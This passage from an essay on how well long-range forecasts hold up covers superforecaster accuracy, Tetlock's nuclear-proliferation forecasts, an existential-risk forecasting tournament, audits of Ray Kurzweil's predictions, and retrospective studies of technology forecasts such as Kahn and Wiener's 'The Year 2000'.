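A graph from the project's unpublished final report, which Muehlhauser reproduces, shows AUC by the number of days left before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters were close to chance. Superforecasters were well above it, and roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. So the apparent one-year limit applied only to ordinary forecasters. Luck probably explains little of the difference, because the graph starts in the project's second year, after the first superforecasters had earned the title.

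The results need careful interpretation because most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also points out that superforecasters are a tiny, self-selected minority and that tournament questions are highly constrained. Each question needs wording that puts its answer beyond dispute, which is difficult for an event like the arrival of AGI.

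Part of the usual decline in accuracy with lead time also comes from organisers wording questions around a deadline. If a region has a 0.1 per cent chance of a strong earthquake each day, a forecaster who knows only this rate gives a 31 per cent chance of one within a year. If eleven months pass without one, she gives 3 per cent for the last thirty days, and if one has already happened, she gives 100 per cent. Her score improves greatly near the deadline although she has learned nothing about future earthquakes.

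### Forecasts twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues later scored some of the long-range forecasts that 13 experts had made in 1988 and 34 had made in 1997. The experts estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. They spent about a minute on each country.

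The AUCs appear in a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). Meliorism is Tetlock's name for the view that people can get somewhat better at forecasting.

| Topic | Forecasters | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes and secessions | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

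If nobody could predict more than a year ahead, every number in this table would be close to 0.5. Specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate over 25 years as over 5. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea each a 71 to 75 per cent chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. They gave 52 per cent to Iran, which did not, and 4 per cent to a group of twelve less likely candidates.

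The researchers also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of new nuclear powers would have scored about 0.078, which is a demanding baseline because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency. Generalists averaged 0.057 and specialists 0.034, less than half the baseline. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, but both did better than the baseline of 0.128.

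These scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked. They chose slow-moving matters that most forecasters would have some chance of predicting. After 25 years, only 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions had a "yes" outcome. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right 88 per cent of the time about nuclear weapons and 78 per cent about borders.

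AUC gives no credit for predicting "no" every time, but easy questions can still raise it. Suppose a list of 40 countries includes ten with weapons programmes, and three of those ten later test a bomb. A forecaster knows which countries have programmes but can't tell the ten apart, so she gives each of them 30 per cent and the rest zero. When we compare a country that tested with the 37 that didn't, she ranks 30 pairs correctly and ties on seven:

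(30 + 7 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.91

If the list had contained only the ten countries with programmes, every comparison would have been a tie and her AUC would have been 0.5. So generalists could score near 0.89 mostly by knowing that countries such as Sweden were unlikely to become nuclear powers. To score higher, specialists must also have ranked the serious candidates fairly well.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. All the "yes" outcomes on nuclear weapons came from three countries, and Pakistan tested in response to India. Tetlock and colleagues accept that a sceptic could accuse them of "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results disprove the claim that all long-range forecasting is impossible, since one clear exception is enough, but they can't show how much of the future is predictable.

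Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war. Nuclear specialists gave it a lower probability than generalists did, 11 per cent against 18 per cent over 25 years, and scored better because no war happened. They would have scored worse if one had. Until an event first happens, scoring always favours whoever gives it the lowest probability. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem.

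### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report, covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Most of the lead times were therefore three years or less, though still longer than the supposed one-year limit.

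Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
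| Score on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3 per cent chance, about one in 43 of them should happen. Both groups were too low on all four questions, which is harder to put down to bad luck than a single surprise of that size. But the questions were closely related. People who misjudge how fast language models will improve will probably get all of them wrong, so this was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

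Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for experts. Kurzweil's complaint that experts underrate progress is therefore true of AI in this tournament but false of these technologies. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

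Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" baseline, but no evidence that they beat the trend. Trend extrapolation did well against some of the world's best forecasters, but the choice of questions again contributed a lot to this result. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

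We can learn little about dating milestones from the success of the trend baseline. Nobody had yearly olympiad results for AI that climbed steadily towards gold. To forecast the medal from a trend, someone would have had to choose a related test, extend its scores and guess which score would be good enough for gold. Kurzweil faces the same problem with his threshold for the brain.

The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were also all close to zero. This could be because the short-run scores were so similar, or because the two tasks require different knowledge. Either way, a good record over three years is not much of a guide to whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

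### What forecasters can predict beyond a year

People can forecast some measured quantities well beyond a year, especially those whose yearly noise is small compared with their trend. Moore's 1975 rule for the number of components on a chip, for example, stayed fairly accurate for almost half a century. Forecasters can also predict with good accuracy that most borders and most countries' weapons policies will stay the same, though such forecasts are seldom surprising.

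The nuclear forecasts show that people can sometimes predict important events too. In their follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs certain technology and a strong political reason to build a bomb, so a specialist can check which countries have both. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowing one case doesn't help much with the next. Treisman expects expertise to be most useful where the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

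By this standard, the human-level AI that Kurzweil forecast was partly predictable in 1999. Cheap computing was a known requirement, and he could project its price from a long record. But nobody in 1999 knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, whereas scientists had known how to build a nuclear bomb since 1945. A forecaster could list some of the requirements for human-level AI but couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

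The dates of discoveries, sudden changes in a trend and events with many unrelated causes are much harder to forecast. For these, the most useful forecast gives a probability for each of several dates, such as 20 per cent by 2029 and 60 per cent by 2050, which the forecaster revises as evidence arrives. Yudkowsky's doubts about confident dates apply to forecasts that name a single year three decades ahead without a probability, but not to forecasts of this kind.

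## How Kurzweil's own predictions turned out

The 2029 date is one of many forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Its chapters on 2009 and 2019 describe the computers, schools, wars, medicine and economy of those years, and Kurzweil says he based his predictions on the law of accelerating returns. He rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly so. Two groups of volunteers who graded the 2009 chapter found 42 and 30 per cent of its statements true or weakly true. Luu, who used a different list of predictions, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

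### The audits

Kurzweil first scored his own predictions in January 2010, in reply to Michael Anissimov, a blogger who had listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that the book had made 108 predictions for that year. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Another 3 were partly correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94 per cent. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reported these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article published before he had seen any grades for individual predictions.

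In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) then gave each prediction a grade and a short defence. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book, 39 more than in January, although the book had not changed. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent that his admirers still quote. Since January, the number of partly correct predictions had risen from 3 to 17, while the number of failures had stayed at three, if we count the two that he had earlier rated as ten years off.

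Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at random and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited other graders, who rated 172 statements from the chapter on a five-point scale from true to false (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings. They rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 50 per cent false.

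| Audit | Text and number of statements | Graders | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | Predictions for 2009, counted as 108 | Kurzweil | Entirely correct to wrong | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | Predictions for 2009, counted as 147 | Kurzweil | Four grades | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong, 2013 | Predictions for 2009, counted as 172 | Nine volunteers | Five grades | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
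| Armstrong, 2013 | The same 172 | Volunteers from the website Youtopia | Five grades | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong, 2020 | Predictions for 2019, counted as 105 | 34 volunteers | Five grades | 24% true or weakly true, 65% false or weakly false |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list of his predictions, for various years | Luu | Accuracy as written | 7% accurate |

The first four rows cover the same chapter, so they are the fairest comparison. The two volunteer groups' scores differed by 12 percentage points on identical statements, which shows how much the score depends on the grader. But both were far below Kurzweil's own figure. To check whether a few people who graded many statements had caused the result, Armstrong gave each of the nine graders equal weight, and the result hardly changed.

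Luu's figure is harder to compare with the others because Wikipedia's editors chose which predictions to list and may have preferred the most striking ones. The 2020 result covers forecasts made twenty years ahead instead of ten, so one would expect a lower score. The 2020 graders agreed moderately well. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97 points, compared with 2 for an even split between "true" and "false".

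None of the panels was a random sample. Armstrong's graders were online volunteers, and one reader suspected they would be less charitable to Kurzweil than he is to himself. Kurzweil complained that earlier critics picked out his failures, including one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. Armstrong's exercises avoided this kind of selection by covering the whole chapter.

### Three predictions graded in full

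Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, though keyboards would still be in use, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He rated this "partially correct". He explained that dictation did not yet produce most text, that phones had only just become powerful enough for it, and that an iPhone dictation app had become popular in December 2009. He reported 99.5 per cent accuracy with a desktop program after ten minutes of training on his voice.

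Armstrong marked the prediction false in his trial, which is the better verdict. He had never seen anyone dictate a long document, and in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the software did far worse than human transcribers. Kurzweil's 99.5 per cent doesn't contradict those tests, since one trained speaker dictating clearly is much easier to transcribe than a conversation. Of the three claims in the prediction, only the one about keyboards was true, and that claim was that something would stay the same.

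The second prediction was that cables would be disappearing, and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use short-range wireless links. Kurzweil rated it correct and added that he hadn't said cables would be gone. Armstrong looked at the cables in his office and called it weakly true. One of his readers judged the five devices separately and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. The verdicts differ because the prediction describes both a trend away from cables and a world where wireless links are normal. Armstrong's verdict seems fair. Kurzweil was right about the trend, but it was easy to foresee in 1999, a year after a group of electronics companies had announced Bluetooth.

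Kurzweil also predicted that, after music, pictures and films, the most popular digital entertainment would be software for virtual experiences. Users would raft down virtual rivers, hang-glide in a virtual Grand Canyon or have intimate encounters with film stars. Kurzweil rated this correct, citing the Nintendo Wii, Microsoft's Kinect (which went on sale in 2010) and simulators for rafting and hang-gliding. Armstrong considered the prediction false if Kurzweil meant virtual reality, because very few people had it. If Kurzweil meant video games with better graphics, games with rafting or flying already existed in 1999. Armstrong settled on "weakly false". A plain "false" would also be defensible, because the prediction is interesting only if it refers to virtual reality, and on that reading it was wrong.

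Armstrong, the outside grader, was not always harsher than Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that people would routinely make purchases and reservations by speaking to computers, often represented by an animated character. He rated this prediction partly correct and doubted that such systems would become ubiquitous in the next few years. Armstrong, whose trial counted anything that had happened by the end of 2011, rated it weakly true because of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

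### Why the verdicts differ

Graders first have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is false as a whole, but splitting it in two gives one miss and one hit, or 50 per cent. One of Armstrong's volunteers graded it that way and objected that the second half was trivial. A forecaster can therefore raise his score by mentioning things that won't change. In his own audit, Kurzweil marked himself "correct" three times for saying, in three places, that virtual reality would still be poor at imitating touch.

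Allowing some error in dates raises Kurzweil's score only modestly. If the 12 "essentially correct" predictions are counted as wrong, it falls from 86 to 78 per cent. He defends the category by saying that he made his forecasts by decade, and that critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. As an example, he describes a film of his in which an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case, he says, Mitch Kapor would win their $20,000 bet, but Kurzweil's vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

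Allowing an error of a few years is fair for the 1999 forecast, since four years is a small error in thirty. It is much more generous for a ten-year forecast of something most engineers already expected, because only the date is hard to predict. The same allowance can't apply to Kurzweil's 2026 statement that AGI will arrive by 2029 at the latest.

Most of the gap comes from how strictly the graders read words such as "common" and "typical". Kurzweil often accepts a product's mere existence as evidence. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and reached nearly a dozen by counting the printer on a desk and the several processors inside one device. He predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. The example he gave of one in service was the Raven, a surveillance aircraft with a 4.5-foot wingspan,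 and the smaller ones he mentioned were still in development. He also rated as correct a prediction that paraplegic people would walk with computer-controlled "walking machines", and his first example was the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs.

Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009 was false. He told Anissimov that many or even most semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie answered with a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would reach only about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. In October, Kurzweil limited the claim to image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices, and himself quoted a similar forecast of 6 per cent.

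Rennie's broader complaint is that Kurzweil rejects literal readings when they count against him but relies on exact wording when it helps. Kurzweil had told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability but that reviews should avoid bias and "myopic interpretations". He also objected to Rennie's article, emphasizing the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted by mistake. Kurzweil is right about the wording of some predictions. He wrote that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", which was true because some military units had them. But he had said that translating telephones would be "commonly used", and apps that first appeared in the second half of 2009 don't meet that standard.

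Graders can also be wrong about the facts, for example because they haven't heard of a new product. One of Armstrong's readers suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again, which would separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about wording.

The statements also depend on one another, so 172 of them provide less evidence than the number suggests. Kurzweil used the same translation app, Jibbigo, to support two predictions, and rated one "essentially correct" and the other "correct". Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of statements by

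1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of statements in each related group and ρ measures how closely their results go together. If the 172 statements came in groups of four with ρ = 0.5, they would be worth about 69 independent ones. The standard error of the 42 per cent score would then rise from 3.8 to 5.9 points. Even that is far too little to explain the gap between 42 and 86.

Kurzweil attached no probabilities to these predictions, so nobody can check his calibration. Leaving out the undecided ratings, the nine volunteers judged about 48 per cent of the statements true. Had he given each statement a 50 per cent chance, this would have been excellent calibration, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Had he given each 95 per cent, which is closer to how the book reads, the score would have been

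0.48 × 0.05² + 0.52 × 0.95² ≈ 0.47

which is much worse than tossing a coin.

There is also no measured baseline for these scores. Armstrong considered even 30 per cent well above chance, because most specific claims about the future turn out false, but when a reader asked how he had calculated the chance level, he said it was a subjective impression. He concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". A better baseline would be what other informed people expected in 1999. Someone could have asked a group of engineers then to mark which of Kurzweil's statements they believed. One reader had done this alone as a high-school student, writing in the margins of the book.

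Kurzweil's best-known success is the forecast in his 1990 book that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide networks of libraries and information services. The idea was not original. Rennie notes that France began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network in 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them for things such as looking up phone numbers and meeting strangers. About 750,000 Americans were also paying for online services that year. But the New York Times reported in 1987 that the American version of this vision had proved illusory, so Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting it to succeed.

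### Hits and misses by subject

Kurzweil's predictions were much more accurate in some fields than in others. The table gives examples from the chapters on 2009 and 2019, plus the life-expectancy forecast from his 2001 essay, each judged by the ordinary meaning of its words.

| Subject | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and communication | Portable computers overtake desktops; most phones are wireless; music and books arrive as downloads | Computers are common in rings and earrings; nanotubes replace silicon in chips by 2019 |
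| Language software | Pocket-sized machines read print aloud to blind people | People dictate most text; deaf people commonly read live transcripts of speech |
| Virtual reality | Touch is still limited | Virtual experiences are a leading form of entertainment by 2009 |
| Nanotechnology | No clear success | Nanotechnology is in wide use by 2019 |
| Medicine | No clear success | Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year |
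| The economy | Output is higher in 2009 than in 1999 | The expansion is continuous |

Kurzweil's best predictions concerned consumer electronics, though some came true more narrowly than it now seems. In the third quarter of 2008, manufacturers worldwide sold 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops, so his forecast that people would mainly use portable computers came true about a year before his deadline. Companies often spend several years developing a product, so an inventor with good contacts could already see some of these products coming in 1999. Kurzweil's own company sold the pocket-sized reading machine that fulfilled one of his forecasts, which was an achievement but is little evidence of his ability to forecast what other people will do.

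Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. In the 2020 exercise, the graders agreed completely on only five of the 105 statements, and they rated all five false. Armstrong singled out virtual reality as a field that had badly hurt Kurzweil's record.

Kurzweil's predictions about language software are the most relevant to his 2029 forecast. Most of those for 2009 failed, but a reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that several for 2019 had come true just in time. By then people could use live captions and hold a conversation through a translation app. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this by extrapolating the progress of existing speech and translation methods, and thought Kurzweil had mainly overestimated change in hardware and biology. The successful language predictions give the 2029 forecast some support, although translating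 a sentence is far easier than passing a rigorous Turing test.

In medicine, Kurzweil was sometimes too vague to be proved wrong. He had high hopes for drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels, and his notes cited a newspaper story that science writers remember as exaggerated. As IEEE Spectrum recounts, he wrote in his main text only that these drugs would help to reduce cancer. In another chapter, an imaginary visitor from the future tells him that they have ended most cancers as major killers, and he replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. If the drugs had worked, readers would have remembered the visitor's claim.

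Kurzweil forecast continuous economic expansion and prosperity up to 2009 "despite occasional corrections". He rated this correct because American output grew by 21 per cent after inflation between 1999 and 2009, with a small decline only in the last year. His own table also shows output per person falling in both 2008 and 2009, by almost 4 per cent in total. The financial crisis would have made the forecast clearly wrong if it had not allowed for corrections. That allowance made it almost certain to come true, since American output has grown over every ten-year period since 1950.

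### A failed trend in life expectancy

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast tests his method more directly than most of these examples, because he extended a trend in the thing he wanted to predict rather than guessing how people would use a technology. In 2001 he predicted that the yearly gain in life expectancy would pass a full year within a decade. He was extending a trend of yearly gains that had grown from a few days in the eighteenth century to a couple of weeks in the nineteenth and almost half a year by the time he wrote. He later explained that he meant the years a person has left to live. If that number grew by more than one each year, people would on average gain time faster than they used it up.

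Kurzweil's forecast required the annual gain in life expectancy to double every ten years, from half a year in 2001 to a full year in 2011. The rate did not double even once. American life expectancy at birth rose by about two years in total between 2000 and 2010 and barely changed over the next nine. Part of the mistake was the starting point, since Luu puts the true gain in the United States around 2001 at 0.2 years per year. Starting from that rate, reaching a full year would have taken 2.3 doublings, or until about 2024.

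Luu also found that life expectancy in the longest-lived groups of Americans was rising by only about 0.1 years per year. These groups were a better guide to the future, because people who have already escaped most causes of early death can gain only by ageing more slowly. Kurzweil himself puts life expectancy at 37 two hundred years ago and close to 80 in 2010, an average gain of about 0.2 years per year, which is much slower than the trend he extended.

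In the 2010 review, Kurzweil agreed that medical progress had been linear because it came from accidental discoveries. He expected this to change now that scientists could read the genome. The cost of doing so had halved every year since 1990, he argued, so medicine was becoming an information technology. The cost did keep falling, but life expectancy did not rise any faster. Before genome data can lengthen lives, researchers still have to find out what causes a disease, develop a treatment and test it on patients for years. Cheap computing similarly removes only one of the obstacles to human-level AI.

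Kurzweil responded to this failure by moving the date. In 2001 he expected the turning point by 2011, but by 2016 he expected it by 2029, so his date had moved 18 years later in 15 years. He has never moved his date for the Turing test, so it is much easier to hold him to that forecast.

### A near hit in computer chess

In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so the prediction was correct. If 1998 is read as his estimate of the year, he was off by only one year.

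Chess suits trend extrapolation unusually well because players have numerical ratings. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the points in a match:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent. Programs also play rated games, so a forecaster can plot their ratings year by year. If a program rated 2,500 gains 40 points a year, it will catch a champion rated 2,800 in seven and a half years. If the champion is 50 points stronger than that, it will take about 15 months longer.

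In chess, the trend metric measured the ability Kurzweil wanted to predict, and the threshold was public. He had neither advantage for human-level AI. Even in chess, luck affected the exact year. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the second match by only one point, 3.5 to 2.5.

### Whether Kurzweil is right but late

Some of Kurzweil's supporters say he describes the future correctly and only gets the dates wrong. A popular version of this claim is that his predictions for 2009 came true in 2019. After the 2020 exercise, Armstrong and his readers discussed two more precise versions, that everything happens ten years after Kurzweil's date or that everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999. One reader gave the first a 15 per cent chance of being right and the second 25 per cent.

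If everything Kurzweil predicted came ten years late, or if it took twice as long as he expected, the world of 2019 should have resembled his 2009. The two ideas can be tested against the real 2009, which should have looked like 1999 under a ten-year delay, but like the world he expected for 2004 if everything took twice as long. Volunteers rated 42 per cent of the statements for 2009 true or weakly true, and laptops, mobile phones and downloads had plainly spread since 1999. "Twice as slow" therefore fits better than a constant ten-year delay.

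Neither fits the individual predictions well. The table compares how long each one took to come true, or has taken so far, with how long Kurzweil allowed.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | What happened | Time taken, compared with his forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion operations per second | 2009 | IBM scheduled one for 2012 | 1.3 times |
| People commonly use translating telephones | 2009 | Late 2010s | About twice |
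| A cheap computer matches his estimate for the brain | 2019 | About 2033 for $1,000, if his later trend holds | 1.7 times |
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | Not by 2026 | At least 2.7 times |
| Intelligent roads carry long-distance traffic | 2009 | Not by 2026; self-driving cars use their own sensors instead | At least 2.7 times |
| Nanotubes replace silicon in computers | 2019 | Not by 2026 | At least 1.35 times |

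Hardware and translation arrived later than Kurzweil predicted, but intelligent roads may never be needed, because engineers found other ways to do what he wanted from them. An estimate of his typical delay based only on the predictions that eventually came true will be too low, because the outstanding ones have longer delays or will never come true.

The "right but late" theory also needs fixed deadlines to be testable, because without them a supporter could go on calling any failure late. Most of the predictions say that some technology will come into use, and once that is true it usually stays true. Kurzweil's score on the old lists should therefore rise over time even if his timing is poor. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029, to test the ten-year delay, and in 2039, to test the doubled one.

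Grading a prediction after its target date can also give it credit for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would happen remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true for many people in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person, and many returned to it afterwards. Extrapolating the price of video calls would not have predicted either change.

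A ten-year delay would move Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the thirty years he allowed in 1999 become sixty, and the date is 2059. Supercomputers took 1.3 times as long as he forecast, and the same ratio would put human-level AI in 2038. His chess forecast came true after seven years instead of eight, which would give 2025. These dates span 34 years, more than the lead time of the original forecast. Kurzweil's record is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact year, but it isn't enough to work out a more accurate one.

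## How other long-range technology forecasts turned out

Volunteers rated between 24 and 42 per cent of Kurzweil's dated predictions true or weakly true. How good that score is depends partly on how other forecasters did over similar periods. One of the closest comparisons is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Kahn was already famous as a nuclear strategist, and the book made him the leading figure in professional futurism.

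### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade a list of 100 technology forecasts. The grades were 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay", a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were.

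This pass mark was strict enough that a forecast failed with seven "Okay" ratings and one "Not Yet", which average 2.125. A true but unremarkable forecast therefore needed an "Okay" from all eight judges, or at least one "Bingo" to offset a "Not Yet". Vague wording made it easier to pass. One of the four best-rated forecasts was that lasers would have multiple applications, which almost any use of lasers would satisfy. The others were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

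Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. He credits the higher accuracy to sustained trends that people could already see in 1967, two years after Moore published his forecast for chips. Kurzweil also did best in computing and communication, so his record is probably typical in this respect.

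The computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. Companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" required only wider use of an existing technology, whereas nobody knew how to make a person hibernate. Human-level AI is also a computing forecast, but in 1999 it was more like hibernation because nobody knew how to build it.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 to come true. His best evidence is their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given the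 innovations on the main list more than 83 per cent. Only about 45 were correct, so they were far too confident.

### Accuracy by method and lead time

Larger studies have compared forecasting methods. Carie Mullins, an engineer, began one line of this work with a 2012 report for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins and three co-authors then tested whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method or on any of eight other attributes (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). Only the method and the lead time made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter lead times.

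The events that experts forecast were the most likely to have happened at all, whether or not the date was right, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. This supports using trends to predict dates, but part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the methods, because people extrapolate when they have a series of measurements and ask experts when they don't.

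Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. A general optimism among forecasters therefore would not explain Kurzweil's own tendency to set dates too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but the data do not explain why.

In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed predictions that various authors made in the 1990s about military technology around 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and again much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky mentions two studies with overall accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent, probably this one and the study by Fye and colleagues. He adds that such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

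### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether forecasts at least ten years ahead were good enough to guide his foundation's grants. He commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins, who planned to check at least 400 such forecasts and look for differences by method, period and subject (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). The researchers registered their plan in advance, but Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from. He was also unconvinced by the null models in this study and the 2013 paper, which estimated how well random forecasts would have done.

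Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. In one forecast from 1964, a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. When the researchers checked whether 400 cities had passed a million inhabitants by 2000, they found figures only for other years and had to guess.

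Even clear forecasts can be hard to score as right or wrong. For 2000, a forecast from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370. A strict grader calculating the percentage of correct predictions would count both as wrong, even though both forecasters had predicted most of the change. A baseline of no change would have missed by about 2 billion people and more than 40 parts per million. Scoring forecasts by the size of their error gives the forecasters credit for coming much closer than that.

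Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and hardly anyone at the time asked other informed people the same questions to get a baseline. The incentives for accuracy were weak too. Forecasters who expect no one to check their results have more to gain from being interesting than from being right, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor the funders behind the most prominent exercises ever checked.

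Muehlhauser concludes that these studies provide little evidence about how feasible long-range forecasting is, and that is a fair judgement of their average scores. Computing forecasts consistently did better than forecasts in other fields, which is better evidence because Albright used the same judges and pass mark for every field. But that comparison doesn't account for differences in how hard the forecasts were.

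### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then co-head of Muehlhauser's foundation, wanted a sample of forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for statements about future technology. Its graders marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

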